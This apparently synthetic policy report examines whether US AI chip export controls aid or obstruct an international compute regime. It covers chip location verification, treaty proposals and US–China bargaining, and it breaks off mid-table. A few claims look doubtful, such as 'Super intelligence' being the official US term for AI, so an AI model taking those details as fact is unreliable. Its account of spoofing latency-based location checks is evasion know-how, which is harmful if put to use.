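# Do unilateral US chip export controls help or hinder an international compute regime?

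## What do the US chip controls do, and what would an international compute regime be?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Companies use these specialised processors to train and run large AI models. China is the main target of the controls. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues them and can change them without any other government's consent. They bind companies worldwide because almost every advanced AI chip depends on American designs, software or tools. Over the same period, researchers have proposed international rules on computing power, or "compute". Some of them see the US controls as the first piece of such a system, or as something Washington could trade for one. Others, including a number of China specialists, think the controls make an agreement with China less likely.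 They differ partly because "agreement" can mean two quite different things.

### Why chips attract regulators

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, and judges compute the easiest for governments to control. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023. The holder of a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre processor design, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC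 relied on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them.

These properties serve different purposes. A state that wants to keep chips from a rival needs them to be excludable and their few makers to be at home or in friendly countries. Two rivals that want to check on each other need chips that inspectors can find and count, wherever they were made, including in Chinese factories.

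Governing AI through compute has limits. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary from the research organisation GovAI, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note that better hardware and algorithms keep lowering the compute that any given ability requires. Some specialised models already need little: AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. They argue that the most capable models will still come from a few large users as long as more compute keeps improving results. Sastry and colleagues list incentives for evasion and "decoupling" among the risks. A country that cannot buy chips has a reason to build its own supply, so a government that exploits the industry's concentration may also reduce it.

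### The case for keeping China dependent

The strategic argument for the controls predates them and was not about AI treaties. *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan 2019), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, identified lithography equipment as a key constraint on Chinese chipmaking and called for coordinated allied controls on it. *Maintaining China’s Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) developed the argument. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, and China produced about 2%. The paper argued that if those three countries refused to sell, China would have almost no chance of building advanced chip factories or keeping them running for the foreseeable future. It estimated that China's share of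 world capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

Khan and Flynn advised the democracies to withhold chipmaking machines from China but keep selling it chips for peaceful commercial uses, though not for the military or surveillance. The chip sales were meant to keep Chinese factories from replacing the imports. They would also, Khan and Flynn argued, preserve the suppliers' leverage over China's conduct on human rights and on regional and global stability. The US controls of 2022 followed this advice on machines but went against it by restricting chips too.

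There was also an early dispute over whether the United States should act alone. ITIF (2020), a Washington technology think tank, urged it to avoid unilateral controls (set by one state, which can change them alone) and to agree on common controls with like-minded countries that could make chips themselves.

In September 2022, weeks before the first rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in a speech that the United States would no longer aim to stay just a couple of generations ahead of competitors in key technologies, but would seek as large a lead as possible. Sullivan called the general approach "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a narrow set of technologies and ordinary trade in the rest. The controls cover a very small share of chips, since Sastry and colleagues estimated that the most advanced AI chips are fewer than one in 400,000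 of all chips. But those few are arguably most of the chips that matter for AI.

### The rules since October 2022

The first rules, in October 2022, restricted exports of chips and chipmaking technology to China. The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* describes their aim as undercutting Chinese manufacturing. The Netherlands and Japan later added controls on equipment. In October 2023 the bureau revised the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the 2022 limits. Quartz (2026) reported that since November 2023, firms headquartered in China have needed a licence for these chips in every country outside the United States.

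The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 at the end of the Biden administration, sorted countries into three tiers of access to AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis. Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal it. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, this left the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms in an ambiguous position for almost a year, until new guidance settled the matter. In January 2026, Baker McKenzie noted, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for some sales to China itself, including Nvidia's H200. Controls have generally tightened since 2022, but not steadily. Because the US can issue, ignore and replace its rules without consulting anyone, it can correct mistakes quickly, but other governments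 can rely on those rules only to a limited extent.

The latest change concerns rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in a third country. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which it filed on 16 November and which took effect on 19 November, restricts this practice. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any overseas data centre that they know will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will judge applications case by case. Data centres that already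 serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, adds that operators must count linked data centres together and that the requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers only after the chips arrive.

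The rule also adds a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore. The bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, meaning the movement of a legally exported chip to a buyer or country not allowed to have it. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this country requirement if they submit monthly reports, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. The limit on serving Chinese firms exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule also narrows the ways chip designers in countries that face a licence requirement can use foreign factories, and it formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US control system.

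The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule but, oddly, attributed its text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The attribution appears without explanation in the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is now the official US term for AI.) Stan quoted a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a bureau rule that the bureau had not written.

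The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how much compute a customer accumulates and uses. That seems right, and it brings the controls closer to an international system. Both require someone to track who uses which chips and how many, although for now the reports go only to Washington.

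### Supplier regimes and reciprocal agreements

In this report, a compute regime is a set of rules on AI chips or their use that several states have agreed to, with some way of checking compliance. The November rule is therefore not a compute regime, however far it reaches. Proposed regimes are of two kinds. In a supplier regime, the states that make chips and chipmaking tools agree to withhold them from others. In a reciprocal agreement, rivals (here the United States and China) accept limits or checks on their own compute.

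*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a detailed supplier regime called the "Secure Chips Agreement". It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states that lack international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for developing the most advanced AI, and members of the agreement would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The regime would build on the existing export controls in stages. The first stage is a chip registry, and reports from six companies might be enough to start it. Random audits would follow, then security features in the chips themselves, possibly including location verification (a technical check that a chip is where it is supposed to be). Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency's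 system only in the last stage. The threat of being cut off would put pressure on those states because chips go out of date quickly and are hard to stockpile.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies, without China, and cites general antagonism, Chinese objections to the export controls, and American and allied fears of espionage as obstacles to Chinese membership. Belfield also argues that the agreement would be less hostile to China than the controls of the time, because China could regain access to chips by giving verifiable assurances. These positions are in some tension, because China would have to accept the verdict of an agency of American allies to which it would probably not belong.

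The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a reciprocal agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition under an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Because neither power trusts the other, much of the design deals with verification, the means by which one party checks that another is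 keeping the agreement. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and each of the two powers could also make independent checks.

This is a drastic version of a reciprocal agreement. Rivals could make one that required much less, such as an exchange of chip counts. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their draft does not exist, and that it would give up the American lead in AI. The draft also keeps export controls, which members would apply to states that stay out. Under Belfield's design, members would have to track their own chips. Both designs therefore combine denial with inspection, but they differ in China's role. China would help write and enforce the rules in MIRI's draft, while Belfield's rules would probably be directed against it.

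### Ten thousand chips in Malaysia

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to put 10,000 H100s in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur and rent some of them to Chinese customers.

| | US rule of November 2026 | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule? | The US government | The member states, on safeguards from the agency | The coalition, under a council that starts with the United States and China |
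| Who checks? | The exporter and the data centre, under US enforcement | The agency and the auditors of the chip registry | Coalition inspectors, with separate US and Chinese checks |
| Who may object? | Anyone may comment, but only Washington decides | Member states, including Malaysia if it joins | Washington and Beijing on the council; Malaysia as an ordinary member |
| Are American chips checked too? | No | Yes, by a body of allies | Yes, and China takes part |

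Under the American rule, the company needs a licence to import the chips and further permission from Washington before it rents more than about 760 of them to Chinese firms. MIRI's draft would require monitoring even with a US licence and whoever the customers are, because the site has 625 times the number of chips that anyone may keep unmonitored. The last row probably matters most to Beijing. The November rule would give no other country a say over the same 10,000 chips if they were in Virginia. Belfield's agency would inspect them, though it is hard to imagine the other members cutting off the country that designs the chips. Only the reciprocal agreement would let China check the chips in Virginia.

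People who think the controls help make two claims. The first is that the controls build parts of a regime: a coalition of supplier states, and tools such as registries and location verification that a later agreement could adopt. For this to be true, other governments would have to follow the rules for their own reasons, and the tools would have to work on chips whose owners do not trust the United States. The second is that the controls give the United States leverage, because China would concede something on AI to have them lifted or to stop them from tightening. An actual concession would be the best evidence of this, and a Chinese request for relief would be weaker evidence. Critics claim that the controls destroy the trust a reciprocal agreement needs and push China towards a chip supply that outsiders cannot monitor. Testing this requires separating the effect of the controls from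 everything else that divides the two countries. Both sides could be right, because a coalition united enough to keep chips from China could work as a supplier regime and, for the same reason, be an obstacle to a treaty with Beijing.

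## Have the controls begun to grow into an international system?

Belfield, who proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, has called the US controls "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime" (quoted in Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). To become such a regime, the controls would need other governments to adopt them and someone able to check where the chips go. There has been progress on both since 2022, but US allies have agreed far more about chipmaking machines than about chips, and most of the checking tools serve American officials looking for smugglers.

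### What the Netherlands and Japan agreed

The October 2022 rules stopped American firms from selling advanced tools to Chinese chip factories, while Dutch and Japanese competitors could mostly keep selling them. In January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding but never published its text, and each then acted under its own law. Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The Dutch requirement began that September and covered ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet. The Dutch government added two older models in 2024. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China.

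The alignment matters because the three countries dominate the market for chipmaking equipment, but it is a weak supplier regime. No treaty binds them, each makes its own licensing decisions, and none inspects how the others apply their rules. They also have no common list of AI chips, so the US still decides by itself which chips to restrict. An older forum, the Wassenaar Arrangement, coordinates export controls among some 40 countries, but it works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block decisions.

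The national rules also leave gaps. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026), which argues for closing these gaps, says China has imported hundreds of DUV immersion machines from the Netherlands. ASML still services machines in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites experts who think China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running without that help.

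The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US Congress, 2026), or MATCH Act, would press the allies to go further. Under the version that House members introduced in April 2026, US agencies would list the chipmaking tools that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet produce at comparable quality and volume. The list would include every DUV immersion machine. Allies that make such tools would have 150 days to stop selling them to China and to stop servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories. Washington could extend the deadline once, by 90 days. If an ally did not comply, the United States would claim jurisdiction over that ally's machines. It could drop the claim once the ally adopted equivalent rules, but would have to revive it if the ally later relaxed them.

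The legal basis is that all these machines rely on some American technology. A company that ignored the order could lose access to that technology and face fines or the seizure of assets, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* in the policy newsletter ChinaTalk. The article adds that the Senate version puts more weight on incentives.

The bill is close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). His was the last approval needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators have softened the ban on servicing, so ASML could maintain restricted tools in China with American permission. The final text had not appeared by 4 December.

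The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's reach beyond US borders. Its foreign ministry said each country should set its own export rules and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reported. The Dutch parliament sent American lawmakers a warning letter, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), and Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress. Money surely plays a part, since China supplied nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year. But the Netherlands itself restricted exports of some ASML machines in 2023, which suggests that it can accept controls on China more easily than American control of Dutch licences.

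CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls the bill's premise that Washington can align its allies "politically ambitious and operationally ambiguous". If the Act works, China will find fewer gaps between national rules. The allies would still have no vote on the list of tools, and a government that tightens its rules under threat has little reason to enforce them with zeal or to keep them when the threat ends. (The Act would expire after five years.)

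### The Diffusion Rule and the deals that replaced it

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closest to a designed world system for chips. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain, were in the top tier and could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes were in the bottom tier and could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Poland, Israel, India and Brazil, were in the middle tier.

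Most of the rule dealt with the middle tier of countries. It capped each of them at 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The 10,000-chip data centre near Kuala Lumpur would have used a fifth of Malaysia's three-year allowance. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer, did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an arrangement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

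Companies could exceed the cap if the Bureau of Industry and Security approved them in advance. They had to meet US federal cybersecurity standards, guard their sites, vet their staff and report on their chips. Firms from top-tier countries could obtain a single approval for projects in many countries if they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The rule therefore governed where large data centres could be built as well as who could buy chips.

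In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Lennart Heim interpreted the rule as an attempt to build an American-led AI ecosystem in which countries would get chips in return for security. He warned that buyers might look elsewhere as alternatives improved. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace likewise described the rule as an American attempt to govern AI's global spread.

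Microsoft and Nvidia expected the rule to drive buyers away. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that it put friendly countries such as Switzerland, Poland and India in a second tier and would push them towards Chinese suppliers. Nvidia complained that officials had drafted more than 200 pages in secret and were restricting technology already found in gaming computers. Both companies stood to lose sales, but their warning about losing buyers is hard to dismiss, because a seller can set conditions only while customers have no better alternative. Nobody can say how many would have left, since the Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply.

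That administration has preferred to bargain country by country. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates for a vast data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap had allowed a country a tenth of that number of H100s over three years. In return, the Emirates agreed to align its national-security rules with American ones, prevent diversion, and invest in data centres in the United States. That November the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to the Emirati company G42 and as many to Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

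The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes foreign sales of American AI. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data systems, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government selects packages to support with finance and diplomacy. The order's stated aims include reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Export controls still apply to the sales.

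None of this amounts to a compute regime in the sense used here. The Diffusion Rule had common standards and ways to check compliance, but no other state had agreed to it. The Gulf governments each agreed to terms with Washington, but they have no obligations to each other. Neither can inspect an American data centre or object if Washington changes its policy.

Bilateral agreements can grow into an international system. In the 1950s the United States supplied nuclear reactors and fuel under bilateral agreements that gave it inspection rights, and in the 1960s it began to transfer those inspections to the International Atomic Energy Agency. That agency already existed by then, but no comparable agency exists for chips.

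### How to locate a chip

Inspectors can check in person whether an exported chip has stayed in Malaysia, but visits are expensive and can fail. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reports that the alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

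Measuring signal delay is one way to check a chip's location remotely. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server.

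Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 km away, well inside the circle, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply from Hainan through ordinary fibre would take at least about 20 milliseconds, so the 10-millisecond reply rules China out. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip might be in China, or it might be in Malaysia on a slow network. The method is harder to use near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in well under 2 milliseconds to rule China out.

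Someone hiding a chip can always add delay, which makes the chip look farther away. Making it look nearer is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to try. A private fibre line can be faster than the ordinary internet speeds an estimate may assume, and an adversary who controls a landmark can falsify the timings. A thief who extracts the chip's key could also answer from a computer in the right country. The check works only once the chip is running and connected, so it can't detect diversion during shipping.

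Avellar and Grunewald still rate the method highly. They estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5–12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia, and engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) also finds delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, the most workable approach, but it warns of "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

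Location checks are the simplest kind of hardware-enabled mechanism, meaning a feature built into a chip or server that reports on or limits its use. In the CNAS report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed a more ambitious programme in which each AI chip would have a secure module that could, for example, require a renewable licence before the chip would run at full performance. They noted that phones and some data-centre chips already contain much of the necessary technology, though it would need hardening against determined attackers. They argued that the programme required neither secret monitoring nor back doors.

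Congress has taken up the simpler idea in the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 and passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. It is one of the two bills joining the MATCH Act in the defence package. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee's text would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism for exported AI chips. Delay checks would satisfy this requirement, but so would "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can prepare for them, and the Super Micro case supports this objection.

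The chip industry has partly come to accept tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to run its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start.

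### Could rivals use the same tools?

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that enforcing export controls is a chance to test methods that a later AI agreement could use. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and seven include on-site inspectors, both of which would also help the US enforce its controls. Only three include export controls on AI chips. An agreement could therefore use the enforcement methods without keeping the export controls they were built for.

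A reciprocal agreement would have to cover American data centres, but the Chip Security Act applies only to chips that leave the country. The engineering would be easy because the chips are the same, but Washington would find it harder to let a foreign or joint body learn where the chips in America are.

Chinese-made chips are a harder technical problem. Nvidia can update the software on its own products and knows which keys belong to them. It can do neither for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei has no reason to give an American agency that power. China could install its own location mechanism, but American officials would need proof that it reported accurate locations and that every chip had one. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), export controls help by concentrating compute in fewer countries, which reduces the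 number of governments that must take part in verification. That helps with third countries but doesn't make chips from Chinese factories easier to check.

Inspectors could count Chinese chips in their data centres and monitor the factories that make them. Instruments that measure power and network traffic from outside the chips might then show what the chips are doing, although Koopmanschap and Barten leave open whether such methods would cover every case. They worry more about chips that are already hidden. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.1 million only to China as a whole, and the rest to small and unknown owners. Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft agreement would leave at most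 16 H100s unmonitored, far fewer than satellites can reliably find.

Both sides would also have to trust the tools, and China has already shown that it is suspicious of them. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market, and to provide documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also argued publicly against kill switches, saying that hackers could exploit them.

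The regulator may have had other motives, such as steering buyers towards Chinese chips, and it published no evidence of a back door. But its fear had some basis, because members of Congress were openly asking for tracking. Faisal reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can now track chips for US government audits. Location software is not a kill switch, but Chinese officials have little reason to take the word of a company under American law on that. When the chip bills advanced in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

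CSET recommends that a third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest, but the US government would certify it. Some researchers have proposed hardware that neither China nor the US would have to take on trust. One design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, uses a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Its designers recommend open-source security components, Ansari notes, so Chinese and American engineers could inspect the same plans. They would still have to check that the finished parts matched those plans, perhaps by dismantling random samples. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready in under two years and fitted to existing chips, including, in principle, Chinese ones.

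Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. Export enforcement needs only a check that catches many smugglers, whereas a treaty needs checks that can withstand a government with its own chip designers and intelligence services. Ansari would accept hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than require hardware that nobody can break. Even so, Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to deploy widely. If the two governments started in 2027, most chips would not have them until between 2032 and 2035. Physical inspections could begin at once, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but each country would have to let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

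## Do the controls give the United States something to trade with China?

Chinese officials have little reason to let American inspectors into their data centres unless they get something in return. The United States could offer to relax its chip controls, or promise not to tighten them. But most people who have worked this idea out at length want to use the controls to preserve an American lead in AI rather than sell China the chips. They expect that lead to persuade China to negotiate.

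### A lead first, an agreement later

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, described an "entente strategy" in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its own supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and delay its adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then combine military superiority with an offer to share the benefits of AI. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete.

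Amodei's 2026 essays discuss negotiation more, but they oppose chip sales to China just as firmly. In January, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) opposed selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chipmaking tools or data centres. Amodei put China several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and expected powerful AI to arrive within those years. He wrote that democracies could use the time they gained to build AI more carefully. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing development in three steps, the last of which is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and verifiable. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), the same essay asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote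 access. Amodei would therefore negotiate with China while keeping the controls. China's commerce ministry attacked the September essay within two days.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was more explicit about the order of events in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that the United States should make China an offer once it was clear that America would win decisively and China knew it could not catch up. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for safety rules and nonproliferation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a milder version of the argument in May 2026, when he said China was willing to talk because America was ahead. Announcing plans for AI talks that month, he called the United States "the undisputed leader in the world", Semafor reported.

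In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect great powers to deter each other by threatening sabotage. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Chip controls belong to a separate nonproliferation programme, in which governments would track high-end chips much as they track fissile material, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. China would hold back because it feared sabotage, and would get no chips in return. The controls could still weaken deterrence if they push China towards a hidden chip supply, because its data centres would then be harder to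 find and threaten.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose something closer to ordinary bargaining. They argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should use the threat of "throttling" China to win a deal that slows both countries. Their argument is a direct objection to Aschenbrenner's offer, which depends on China accepting that it has lost.

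The controls can produce an AI agreement in any of these ways only if they hurt Chinese developers. Washington also has to be willing to ease them, or hold back from tightening them, in return for commitments about AI. Beijing has to want that enough to accept limits, and the advantage has to last until the two sides have a deal.

### How much do the controls hurt?

Both sides of this dispute cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company that in January 2025 released R1, a model close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and that the final training run cost about $5.6 million. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so the result shows what a good team could do with chips that the first rules allowed and is little evidence about the later rules. Many people nonetheless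 took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Amodei made a similar point in an interview with ChinaTalk, saying that whether DeepSeek stayed near the frontier would depend on how many chips it could get.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that chips matter less than they did because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same hardware, so no government can treat chips as a permanent chokepoint. It concedes that the controls do limit the computing power of Chinese firms. In The Cipher Brief, James Sanders of CNAS argues, by contrast, that advancing the frontier still takes ever more compute, so a country short of chips can follow closely but not lead.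 Companies with plenty of chips can also copy the efficiency methods.

Smuggling weakens the controls, but nobody knows well by how much. In a 2025 report for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A range that wide makes Chinese compute hard to count. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used to say there was no evidence of diversion. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in December 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, he admitted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

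China's own factories do not make up the shortage. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, according to The Wire China. That is not far above the median estimate for chips smuggled in 2024. Huawei reportedly planned to make around 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. In December 2025 Chris McGuire, a former Biden official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated that the total computing power of the chips Huawei made that year was about 5% of Nvidia's. He projected that the share would fall to about 2% by 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

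The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Smuggled chips, rented chips, chips bought before the bans, clever engineering and "distillation" (training a model on the outputs of a better one) help explain how Chinese developers stay so close with so few domestic chips. The controls do hurt China, but a Chinese official deciding what relief is worth would probably consider the seven-month lag as well as the 5%. That official might offer more for relief if AI systems soon do most AI research, because a chip shortage would then slow every later advance.

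### What has Washington traded the controls for?

The Biden administration said it would not trade the controls away. Jake Sullivan, who oversaw them as national security adviser, told The Wire China that he still thinks they "should not be up for negotiation". The second Trump administration has repeatedly eased controls in return for something.

In April 2025 the administration in effect banned sales of the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market. The ban cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, according to ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*. That summer the administration reversed the ban in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The two countries were also in a separate dispute over rare earths, metals needed for magnets, motors and weapons, whose supply China dominates. After China suspended exports of rare earths and magnets, Washington restricted exports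 of chip design software. It lifted the restriction in July when Beijing agreed to resume some sales.

A larger exchange followed that autumn. Washington had extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and Beijing had announced far-reaching new licensing rules for rare earths. Both governments suspended those measures for a year after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea in October. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He called the payment a tariff, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) notes, and officials collect it when the chips enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

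| When | What Washington eased | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Restrictions on chip-design software | Some rare-earth exports |
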